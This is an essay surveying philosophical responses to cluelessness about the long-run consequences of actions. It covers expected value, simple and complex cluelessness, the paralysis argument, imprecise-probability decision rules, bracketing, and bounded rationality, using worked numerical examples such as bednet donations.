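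We can have reason to prefer one act to another without knowing which will have the better consequences. Frank Jackson showed this with the example of a doctor who has three drugs. The first relieves most of a patient's symptoms, which is worth 90. One of the other two is a complete cure worth 100 and the other is fatal and worth 0, but she can't tell which is which. She knows that the first drug is not the best of the three, but she should still prescribe it because its expected value is 90, while each of the others has an expected value of 50.

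It also doesn't follow that acting is incoherent. Someone with no reason to favour either option can still pick one, as Buridan's ass should have done instead of starving between two equally good meals. Staying at home doesn't avoid unforeseeable consequences, since that also changes who is born. Lenman didn't claim that acting makes no sense. He thought people should try to live decently, attend to what is near them, and ordinarily treat invisible consequences as no moral concern of theirs.

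### Why the expected gain survives

Suppose that helping the old lady brings a foreseeable gain of 10. The difference in later, unforeseeable consequences between helping and walking on follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of a million. This difference averages zero, so the expected gain from helping is still 10. But the chance that helping turns out better is only about 50.0004%. Lenman is therefore right that we can't tell which act will turn out better, but the expected gain is still a reason to help.

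Lenman foresaw this reply and raised several objections, which the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell answers in an essay also called *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*. One objection is that the reason to save a life must be extremely weak if the life is a drop in the ocean of unforeseeable consequences. Chappell replies that the strength of the reason depends on the value of the life itself, which doesn't shrink because other lives are also at stake.

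Lenman also thought it was sophistry to treat an expected value of zero that comes from total ignorance like one that comes from knowing that nothing will happen. Chappell agrees that the two differ, but thinks the difference doesn't change what we should do. If the gods gave you a box, and you knew that opening it would either cause or prevent a future holocaust but had no idea which, you should be very anxious and wish you knew more. But your ignorance would give you no reason either to open the box or to leave it shut.

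Even if the expected-value reply failed, this might not refute consequentialism. Chappell argues that we should first ask what matters, and only then whether we can find out how to promote it. If we couldn't find out, we wouldn't know what to do, but people's lives would matter just as much. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, similarly argues that cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism troubles people who believe in an external world.

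### Patterns instead of single acts

Joanna Burch-Brown's *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) gives a statistical reply. Even if we can't predict what one act will lead to, we may have good reason to think that a certain pattern of acts tends to have better consequences. We can then recommend strategies based on that pattern, such as following a rule or developing a character trait.

The law of large numbers explains why a pattern of acts can be more predictable than a single act. If the unknown effects of different acts are independent, repeating an act *n* times multiplies the expected gain by *n* but the spread (standard deviation) only by the square root of *n*. With a gain of 10 and a spread of 100 per act, 400 acts have about a 98% chance of doing more good than harm overall. With a spread of a million, reaching the same probability takes 40 billion acts. So if hidden effects are as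 large as Lenman supposed, an individual can't be confident that a lifetime of good deeds will do more good than harm, though each deed still has a positive expected value.

Burch-Brown also notes that the law applies only if events behave as though they had an underlying probability distribution. Rolls of dice do, because many small influences cancel out, but it is hard to say exactly when this happens. Burch-Brown doubts Tyler Cowen's suggestion that cluelessness undermines only small-scale acts, because larger acts may have proportionately larger hidden consequences.

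### Are the unknown effects really symmetric?

In the example of the old lady, the expected gain stays at 10 only because the unknown effects are as likely to favour helping as walking on. Greaves defends this assumption by pairing up the possibilities. Helping might lead, through a chain of small delays, to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but walking on might lead to one in the same way, and we have no reason to think either more likely.

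Lenman objected that this relies on the principle of indifference, according to which we should give possibilities equal probability when we have no more evidence for one than for another. Without restrictions, the principle gives contradictory probabilities. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and you know only that each cover is a single colour. The chance of red is 1/2 if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but 1/10 if they are red and nine other colours.

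Greaves replies that this refutes only the unrestricted principle. We rely on something like the principle when we give even odds to heads and tails on a coin we know nothing about, and so do medical statisticians when they start from "flat" probabilities that favour no result. She admits that nobody has worked out the right restrictions, but thinks a properly restricted principle would clearly cover the old lady's case. Otherwise we couldn't criticise someone who was 90% sure, for no reason, that helping the old lady would produce the dictator.

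Chappell thinks a consequentialist needn't defend any such principle, because you have no reason to revise your estimate until someone shows that helping increases the risk. This puts the burden of proof on the objector, but an estimate of exactly 10 still assumes that the effects it leaves out average to zero. Greaves's pairing of stories at least gives a reason for that assumption.

### When there are reasons on both sides

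Greaves calls this symmetric ignorance *simple cluelessness* and thinks it is harmless. She contrasts it with *complex cluelessness*, which arises when we have some specific reasons to expect one act to have much better later effects than another, other specific reasons to expect the opposite, and it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bednets. When she wrote, charity evaluators consistently ranked it near the top, and the standard calculation counted only the deaths the nets prevent among children under five. But a child who survives may live another sixty years and have children. Lower child mortality also affects how many children other people have. If the population grows as a result, the effects on everyone else may be much larger than the benefit to the child,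 and there are reasonable arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. Emily Clough has raised a different worry, that when outsiders fund health services, governments may do less to provide their own and citizens may demand less of them.

We can't pair up these possibilities as we did with the old lady, because the arguments that the world is overpopulated differ from the arguments that it isn't, and rest on different evidence. No plausible principle requires us to give a claim a probability of 50% whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

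A small change in the probabilities can reverse the conclusion about whether to act. Suppose the direct benefit of a donation is worth 10, and its effects on population are worth +500 if one set of arguments is right and −500 if the other is. If each is 50% likely to be right, the donation has an expected value of 10. If the favourable arguments are only 48% likely to be right, the expected value falls to −10. Few people could explain why their evidence supports 50% rather than 48%.

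One response is to settle on a probability anyway and act on it. Two people with the same evidence might then reach opposite conclusions, and each could be rational. Greaves thinks this view may be correct, but she also explores the idea that such evidence warrants imprecise probabilities, meaning a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. In *Simplifying cluelessness*, Trammell (2019) argues that orthodox decision theory can't handle cluelessness and sketches an account of it that doesn't need imprecise probabilities.

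It is also unclear how many choices are simple. Helping an old lady might encourage passers-by to be kind, or might make her a little more dependent on strangers, and these are specific reasons too. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes the distinction between simple and complex cases altogether, and concludes that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. Still, even in a complex case, Greaves's pairing argument can remove the effects for which we have no specific reasons, leaving only the conflict between the reasons we do have.

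Greaves thinks complex cases are everywhere. A person choosing a degree or a job, or deciding whether to have children or give up caffeine, also has reasons on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them. Most people use their judgement and decide, and she regards constant paralysis over such choices as more like an illness. So the donors who agonise over bednets may worry too much, or something other than these conflicting reasons may explain their discomfort.

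### The paralysis argument

Unknown effects cancel out only if a harm and an equally large benefit count equally. But many people think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and that the reason not to harm one person is stronger than the reason to give another an equal benefit. In an example from Philippa Foot, you are driving to save five people from the tide and can reach them in time only by running over someone on the path. Most people think you must not run that person over.

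MacAskill and Mogensen argue that anyone who holds these views seems obliged to do as little as possible. They imagine a sealed box containing two enchanted dice. If you shake it, you gain a dollar, but a below-average roll saves a life and any other roll kills someone. If killing is worse than saving is good, you should leave the box alone. Driving to the supermarket is much the same, because you gain some milk and, as far as anyone can tell, are as likely to cause deaths in the distant future as to prevent them.

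Suppose driving to buy milk will eventually cause 100 deaths and prevent 100 others, and that causing a death counts twice as much as preventing one. The drive then scores 100 − 200 = −100, plus a little for the milk. If you stay at home, some people will also die and others will escape death, but you merely allow these outcomes, so they count equally and cancel out. Saving a child's life scores worse than buying milk because it changes the future more.

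MacAskill and Mogensen argue that you can't make up the difference by giving extra weight to the benefits you bring about yourself. Suppose you can use a single vial of medicine to save one person, or let someone else use it to save five. You should obviously let the five be saved, so benefits you produce don't count for much more than benefits you allow.

They think the conclusion that we should sit still is absurd, and that people who hold these views about harm must therefore give something up or find a mistake in the argument. The table shows four of the responses they reject.

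| Proposed escape | Reply |
|---|---|
| Effects that are too unlikely to foresee don't count | If a risk is just small enough to ignore when it threatens one person, it isn't when it threatens a million |
| You don't do harm if it comes about through other people's free choices | An arms dealer shouldn't supply a murderous dictator, even if a competitor would |
| A long and obscure chain of events can't count as doing harm | If you press a button on a mysterious machine, knowing that it will kill someone, you have killed them |
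| You can't harm people who wouldn't otherwise have existed | For hundreds of years, many of those harmed would have existed anyway |

The reply that the drive is justifiable to everyone is harder to dismiss. The drive is as likely to help any particular person as to harm them, so nobody is worse off in expectation and the driver is better off. MacAskill and Mogensen respond with an automated ambulance that will run someone over if stopping would cause a larger number of patients on board to die. They think it would be wrong for a community to use it, even if it improves everyone's chances. Some readers will disagree about the ambulance. Those who agree can still object that the community knowingly adopts a machine that will run people over in certain circumstances, while the shopper adopts no such policy.

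Another reply is that staying still may itself count as doing harm. In a case from Jonathan Bennett, an earthquake throws you on top of someone, who will suffocate unless you move. If you lie there, you do more than allow the death. If staying at home makes future deaths happen in the same way, the extra weight on doing harm applies to every option and gives no reason to prefer staying in. MacAskill and Mogensen think such cases are unusual. A man who lies still in a sealed room while settling dust sets off a distant explosion seems only to allow the explosion. But they admit that they aren't sure what makes the earthquake case different, or whether their argument really requires people to sit still.

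They favour escaping this problem by trying to improve the very long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction. The expected long-term benefits of doing so might outweigh the unforeseeable harms, whereas the benefit of a pint of milk can't. But this permits only acts that serve the distant future, so people would have to devote their whole lives to it. It also requires knowing which acts improve the distant future, and complex cluelessness makes it doubtful that anyone knows this.

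### Is there a fact about what would have happened?

Lenman is mainly concerned with what we can know, but he also suggests in passing that there may be no fact about which act would have turned out best. Hájek (2024) defends this idea in detail in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*. Suppose you help the old lady instead of going to the pub. Going to the pub has no consequences, because you didn't do it, so to compare the two acts we have to ask what would have happened if you had gone.

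If the world involves chance, there may be no answer to what would have happened if you had acted differently. Suppose that someone would have tossed a coin after you arrived. It isn't true that the coin would have landed heads, or that it would have landed tails, since it might have done either. The same applies to which sperm would have fertilised an egg, and to everything the resulting child and all later generations would have done.

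Even if the laws of nature fix everything in advance, "if you had gone to the pub" is too vague to pick out one future. You might have arrived 17 or 18 milliseconds after a given second, and perhaps one would have led to a series of Einsteins and the other to a series of Hitlers. Even specifying your arrival exactly wouldn't be enough, because the future also depends on the exact state of the rest of the world.

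Knowing which millisecond was the good one wouldn't help either, because nobody can time their arrival that precisely. Hájek calls this problem "clumsiness". There is a fact about what each of your options would lead to only if we describe them so precisely that you can't choose between them.

Some philosophers reply that there are basic facts about what would have happened under any supposition, though we could never discover them. Hájek finds this extravagant, because it requires a complete unrealised history of the world for every supposition. If he is right, there is no fact about which act would have turned out best, so we aren't ignorant of one.

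Even then, we would have reasons to act. Suppose a psychopath connects a doomsday device to a coin toss. Before the toss, it isn't true that billions of people would die if he did this, but doing it is clearly wrong because there is a 50% chance that they would. Hájek therefore recommends comparing acts by their expected value, which is much less sensitive to small details than their outcomes are. For example, arriving at the pub a millisecond later makes almost no difference to the chance that someone conceives a future dictator.

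He illustrates this with a Galton board, an upright board studded with pegs. Nobody can predict where a single ball dropped from the top will land, but many balls form a bell shape below the point of release. If you move that point left, the whole bell moves left. In the same way, we can be almost certain that giving to Oxfam has better expected consequences than going on a killing spree, even though we can't trace the results of either. We can say the same of the Holocaust, so a consequentialist who judges acts by their expected consequences can reject step 6 of Lenman's argument.

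The comparison works when we know which way an act shifts the bell curve, but in the arguments about bednets and population, the direction is in question. Hájek accepts that many cases are hard, but he thinks "cluelessness" is the wrong word for them, because if someone's probabilities are too imprecise to favour either act, there may be no fact for her to discover about which is better by her own lights.

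## Acting without a complete ranking of the options

A donor whose evidence doesn't settle whether bednets do more good than harm still has to give the money or keep it. In the earlier example, donating had an expected value of +10 if its effects on population were 50% likely to be good, and each percentage point below 50% lowered that value by 10. If her evidence allows any probability from 47% to 50%, the expected value of donating could be anywhere from −20 to +10, while keeping the money is worth 0. Unlike the woman torn between two careers, she may know exactly what she wants, but her evidence is too vague to rank her options.

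### Three rules for one donation

A probability assignment is admissible if it is compatible with the evidence. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing when admissible assignments disagree:

- *Maximality* permits an option unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every admissible assignment.
- *Maximising the worst expected value* means finding each option's lowest expected value on any admissible assignment, and choosing the option for which this is highest.
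- *Minimising the largest regret* means choosing the option that could fall short by the least. An option's regret on an assignment is the gap between its expected value and that of the best option on the same assignment.

| | Expected value at 50% | Expected value at 47% | Worst expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donate | +10 | −20 | −20 | 20 |
| Keep the money | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

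Under maximality she may do either, because each option is better on one of the assignments. The other two rules favour keeping the money, the more cautious option. None of the three rules gives her contradictory instructions, even though her ranking is incomplete.

The two cautious rules can lead to different choices. If the admissible probabilities run from 48% to 51%, the expected value of donating is between −10 and +20, compared with 0 for keeping the money. Keeping the money still has the better worst expected value. But the largest regret is 10 for donating and 20 for keeping the money, so minimising regret favours donating.

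The worst-case rule can also depend on things that the donation doesn't affect. Suppose, with the original range, that an unrelated prospect is worth 30 on the 47% assignment and nothing on the 50% one, whatever she does. Donating then scores 10 on both assignments, while keeping the money scores 30 on the first and 0 on the second. The rule now favours donating, although the donation makes the same difference as before and her regrets are unchanged.

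In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) objects that the worst-case rule is far too pessimistic to be rationally required. He also cites a result showing that the rule can require people to pay to avoid free information. Maximality sometimes permits this too, but never requires it. He claims only that maximality is too plausible to rule out, not that he has proved it correct.

A pair of bets devised by Adam Elga is a problem for maximality. Suppose the evidence allows an event any probability from 10% to 80%. Bet A pays $15 if the event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does, and bet B does the reverse. The expected value of A ranges from −$5 to $12.50 and that of B from −$7.50 to $10, so maximality permits someone offered them one after the other to decline each, even though taking both guarantees a gain of $5.

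She can avoid the loss by comparing whole plans, since taking both bets beats declining both under every probability assignment. But she must then give up the principle that a series of choices is rational if each choice in it is rational. Elga instead concluded that rational probabilities must be precise. Chandler disputes this in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*.

### Is permission too cheap?

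Mogensen applies maximality to a choice between two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children at an average cost of about $7,500 each. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation saved a young child's life for about $4,500. Judged by direct benefits alone, giving to the Against Malaria Foundation seems obviously better, but both gifts may also slightly change the risk of human extinction, and even a minute change could outweigh those benefits. If the evidence leaves the direction of that change open, maximality allows an impartial donor to give to either charity. Mogensen expects the same result for GiveWell's other leading charities. He admits that he can't prove the admissible probabilities are spread widely enough to support this conclusion, and he relies partly on intuition.

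Many people will think that a rule this permissive gives little guidance. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, raise this as a problem for modelling cluelessness with imprecise probabilities. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, reply that a model of someone's uncertainty can be accurate even if we dislike the choices it permits. That seems right, but it doesn't help the donor choose. Maximality still forbids any option that is worse than an alternative on every assignment, but there may be few such options if every choice affects the distant future in unknown ways.

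The range may be even wider because people haven't thought of every possibility. Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin (2026), in *Do You Know What I Mean?*, distinguish being unaware of a possibility from being unaware of distinctions within it. In their example, one person describes oil prices in steps of $10 and another in steps of 100 yuan, or $15. The range from 500 to 700 yuan is $75 to $105, which the first person can only describe as including $80 to $100 and lying within $70 to $110. If she gives each $10 step a 10% chance, she can only say that the probability of a price in the yuan range is between 20% and 40%. If she has never imagined a negative oil price, no range she can describe includes every price below 200 yuan.

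DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that we are in a similar position when we judge effects on the whole future, because we can't conceive of many of the futures that matter and can't trust our intuitions to allow for them precisely enough. He concludes that people who care impartially about all consequences should suspend judgement about which strategies are better. Someone who thinks rational probabilities must be precise will reject this conclusion. Others can accept it and still have reasons to act, because few people care only about the impartial total. The donor, for example, may also care about these particular children.

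### Setting aside what nobody can assess

*Bracketing Cluelessness*, by Kollin, DiGiovanni and colleagues, offers more definite advice. It proposes that we base a decision on the effects we can assess and "bracket" the others. It illustrates this with the two charities. Future generations lose 100 if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The chance of running out is 30% if the money goes to the wish, but anywhere from 30% to 80% if it goes to bednets.

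| | Child at risk of malaria | Child hoping for a wish | Future generations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give to bednets | 10 | 0 | −70 to +5 | −60 to +15 |
| Give to the wish charity | 0 | 1 | +5 | +6 |

The totals don't settle the choice, so maximality permits both. Bracketing sets future generations aside because the evidence doesn't show which gift is better for them. Bednets are then better by 10 to 1. By the same reasoning, the donor who was choosing between bednets and keeping her money should donate, which neither of the cautious rules recommended in the original case.

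The simplest version of bracketing sets aside each person for whom the comparison is unclear. This can select an option that does less good in total. Suppose one fund gives Ann 1 and gives 10 to either Ben or Cara, depending on an event of completely unknown probability. A second fund gives Ann nothing but gives 20 to whichever of Ben and Cara the first would leave out. The second fund always does more good in total, by 20 to 11. But it is unclear which fund is better for Ben, and likewise for Cara, so this version counts only Ann's benefit and selects the first fund. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a version that uses the largest groups for which the comparison is clear as a whole. Here that group is all three people, so this version selects the second fund.

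Even the better version can produce a cycle. In the next table, the event could again have any probability.

| Option | First person | Second person, if the event happens | Second person, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Between A and B, only the comparison for the first person is clear, so A beats B. B beats C for the same reason. But C is clearly better than A for the second person, by enough to outweigh the first person's loss, so C beats A.

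This makes a money pump possible. Suppose someone holds A and will be offered three swaps for it in turn, first a slightly worse version of A, then B, then C. Accepting any offer ends the series. She foresees that she would swap A for C at the end, so she would take B rather than wait for C. Since bracketing ranks the slightly worse A above B, she accepts the first offer and ends up worse off than she started.

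Kollin and colleagues avoid this by first discarding plans that are worse than another workable plan on every assignment when everyone counts. This removes both versions of A, because C beats them. Bracketing then picks B over C. The agent must accept B even though bracketing by itself ranks the slightly worse version of A above it. They think this is justified, but they aren't confident that their rule handles cases where someone could gather more information first.

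The result also depends on how finely we divide the people affected. If we treated the child at risk of malaria and future generations as one group, it would be unclear which charity was better for that group, so bracketing would set the group aside and favour the wish. Kollin and colleagues call for a fine enough division, perhaps into regions of space and time, partly because our acts affect who will exist. A fine division gives the intuitive answer here and generally favours acts with clear benefits in the near future. But someone who doubts that we may ignore the distant future will want an independent reason to divide the world that way.

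### Possibilities nobody has listed

Bracketing works with effects that we can at least name. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) argues that planners needn't pick one theory when the evidence doesn't show which is right. They can work out the range of results consistent with the evidence and apply a rule such as minimising the largest regret. But applying the rule requires a list of possibilities, which may leave out the true one.

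Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, add a "residual state" to the list of states, for everything nobody has thought of. They also give each state a degree of membership from 0 to 1, for how far it belongs on the list. These degrees aren't probabilities and needn't add up to 1, so a planner can raise one state's degree without lowering another's. In the version based on regret, the planner multiplies the regret in each state by that state's degree.

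Their medical example shows how the weighting works. A doctor can watch a patient or treat the illness aggressively. Watching is worth 1 if the patient is healthy and 0 if the patient is ill. Treatment is worth 0.8 either way, because it always works but has side effects. If the chance of illness is 10%, treating has a regret of 0.1, and if it is 40%, watching has a regret of 0.2. If both probabilities get full weight, the doctor should treat. If the 40% figure gets a weight of 0.25, the regret for watching falls to 0.05, and the doctor should watch.

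Nobody knows what the options are worth in the residual state, so Dominitz and Manski set limits on how much better one option could be than the other. For the donor, we can treat the two ends of her original range as fully listed states and give the residual state a degree of 0.5. If unlisted effects could make donating at most 10 better or worse than keeping the money, the weighted regret is at most 5, and she should still keep the money. If they could make donating up to 1,000 better or worse, both options have a weighted regret of 500 and tie.

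The residual state can change the decision when surprises are likely to go one way. With the 48% to 51% range, minimising regret favoured donating. But suppose unlisted effects could make donating up to 100 worse than keeping the money, and never better. Donating then has a weighted regret of 50, so she should keep the money. Dominitz and Manski use this approach to represent the "precautionary principle" as a reason to avoid options prone to unpleasant surprises, even if they look best on the listed possibilities. This is useful for a planner who has some idea which way the surprises would go, but DiGiovanni would deny that we have any such idea about the distant future. Dominitz and Manski admit that people may find it hard to give "none of the above" a degree, and they plan to study whether decision makers find the approach useful.

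### When there is too much to work out

Sometimes the evidence is enough to rank the options, but nobody has time to work through it. In the 1950s, Herbert Simon began to study how people choose with limited time and knowledge. He described a method called satisficing, in which a person decides what would be good enough, looks at options one by one, and takes the first that qualifies.

Suppose a tenant is looking for a flat. Each flat she views is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to her, and each viewing costs her 2 on the same scale. If the best flat so far is worth *x* and is still available, one more viewing will improve on it by (100 − *x*)²/200 on average. This equals the cost of a viewing when *x* is 80, so she should take the first flat worth at least 80. If each viewing cost 8, she should take the first worth at least 60. In both cases, the best policy is to take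 the first flat that is good enough, even though better ones probably exist.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* lists satisficing among proposals to change the standard of rationality for limited agents. The tenant's case suggests that the standard doesn't always need to change, because stopping is also rational by the ordinary standard once we count the drawbacks of searching further. But Simon's method doesn't require her to calculate the figure of 80. She can raise her aim if good flats are easy to find and lower it if they aren't. The method can work badly if she sets a separate minimum standard for price, size and distance, because she may reject a superb flat that is slightly too far away and later take one that barely passes every test.

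Taking the time and effort of thinking into account seems to lead to a regress. To decide how long to search, the tenant has to estimate what she would gain by searching longer. That estimate also takes time, so she must first decide how much time to spend on it, and so on. If she had to justify every decision with an earlier calculation, she could never begin.

She can stop the regress by following a rule that she hasn't justified in this way. Someone who always views five flats may do well without working out whether six would be better. Experience can improve such rules when people make the same kind of choice often and soon see the results. It helps much less with a decision like whether to have a first child.

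Resource-rational analysis, an approach from cognitive science, compares ways of thinking by the quality of the choices they lead to, minus the value of the time and effort spent thinking. Suppose five minutes of comparing phone contracts leads to a choice worth 40 on average, an hour leads to one worth 48, and an hour of the customer's time is worth 10. The quick method scores about 39 and the slow one 38. If the choices were worth twice as much, the quick method would score about 79 and the slow one 86. So a person can be right to think briefly about one choice and at length about another. According to a discussion at Syndicate of David Thorstad's book *Inquiry Under Bounds*, he holds the related view that inquiry is itself a kind of practical decision.

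Researchers who use this approach to explain behaviour can make almost any habit look efficient if they are free to choose how much effort they assume a decision takes. They need to measure that effort independently before they can tell a sensible shortcut from a mistake.

### Judging a choice and making it

The regress arises only if people must apply the standard for a good decision before they decide. A standard defines what makes one act, or one way of deciding, better than another, whereas a procedure is a set of steps that someone follows, which takes time and can go wrong.

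Suppose a nurse has to sort thirty casualties by urgency. A simple rule takes ten seconds per person and gets 90% of them right. A full assessment takes five minutes per person and gets 98% right, but the last patient would wait almost two and a half hours for it. If the standard is to save as many people as possible, the nurse will probably do better with the simple rule. We can use that standard afterwards to judge and improve her method, without expecting her to apply the standard to each patient. We can treat the tenant's rule of always viewing five flats in the same way.

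Thorstad and Mogensen use a similar distinction, between procedural and substantive rationality, to respond to cluelessness. *Heuristics for clueless agents* defends simple procedures that ignore some or all information about long-term effects. Such procedures are often a rational response to cluelessness and don't demand too much of ordinary people. This is a good answer to the worry that anyone who cares about consequences must spend their life calculating them.

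It is less clear that simple procedures can tell the donor what to do. More time would help the nurse but may not help the donor. Hospitals can also check the nurse's rule against what happened to the patients, but nobody can check a rule of ignoring distant effects against those effects. If the donor's evidence can't rank donating above keeping the money, it may not rank a general rule of donating above one of keeping it either. She then needs a reason to follow the rule that doesn't depend on its total consequences. The argument for bracketing would give her one, and so would caring about the children who will sleep under the nets.
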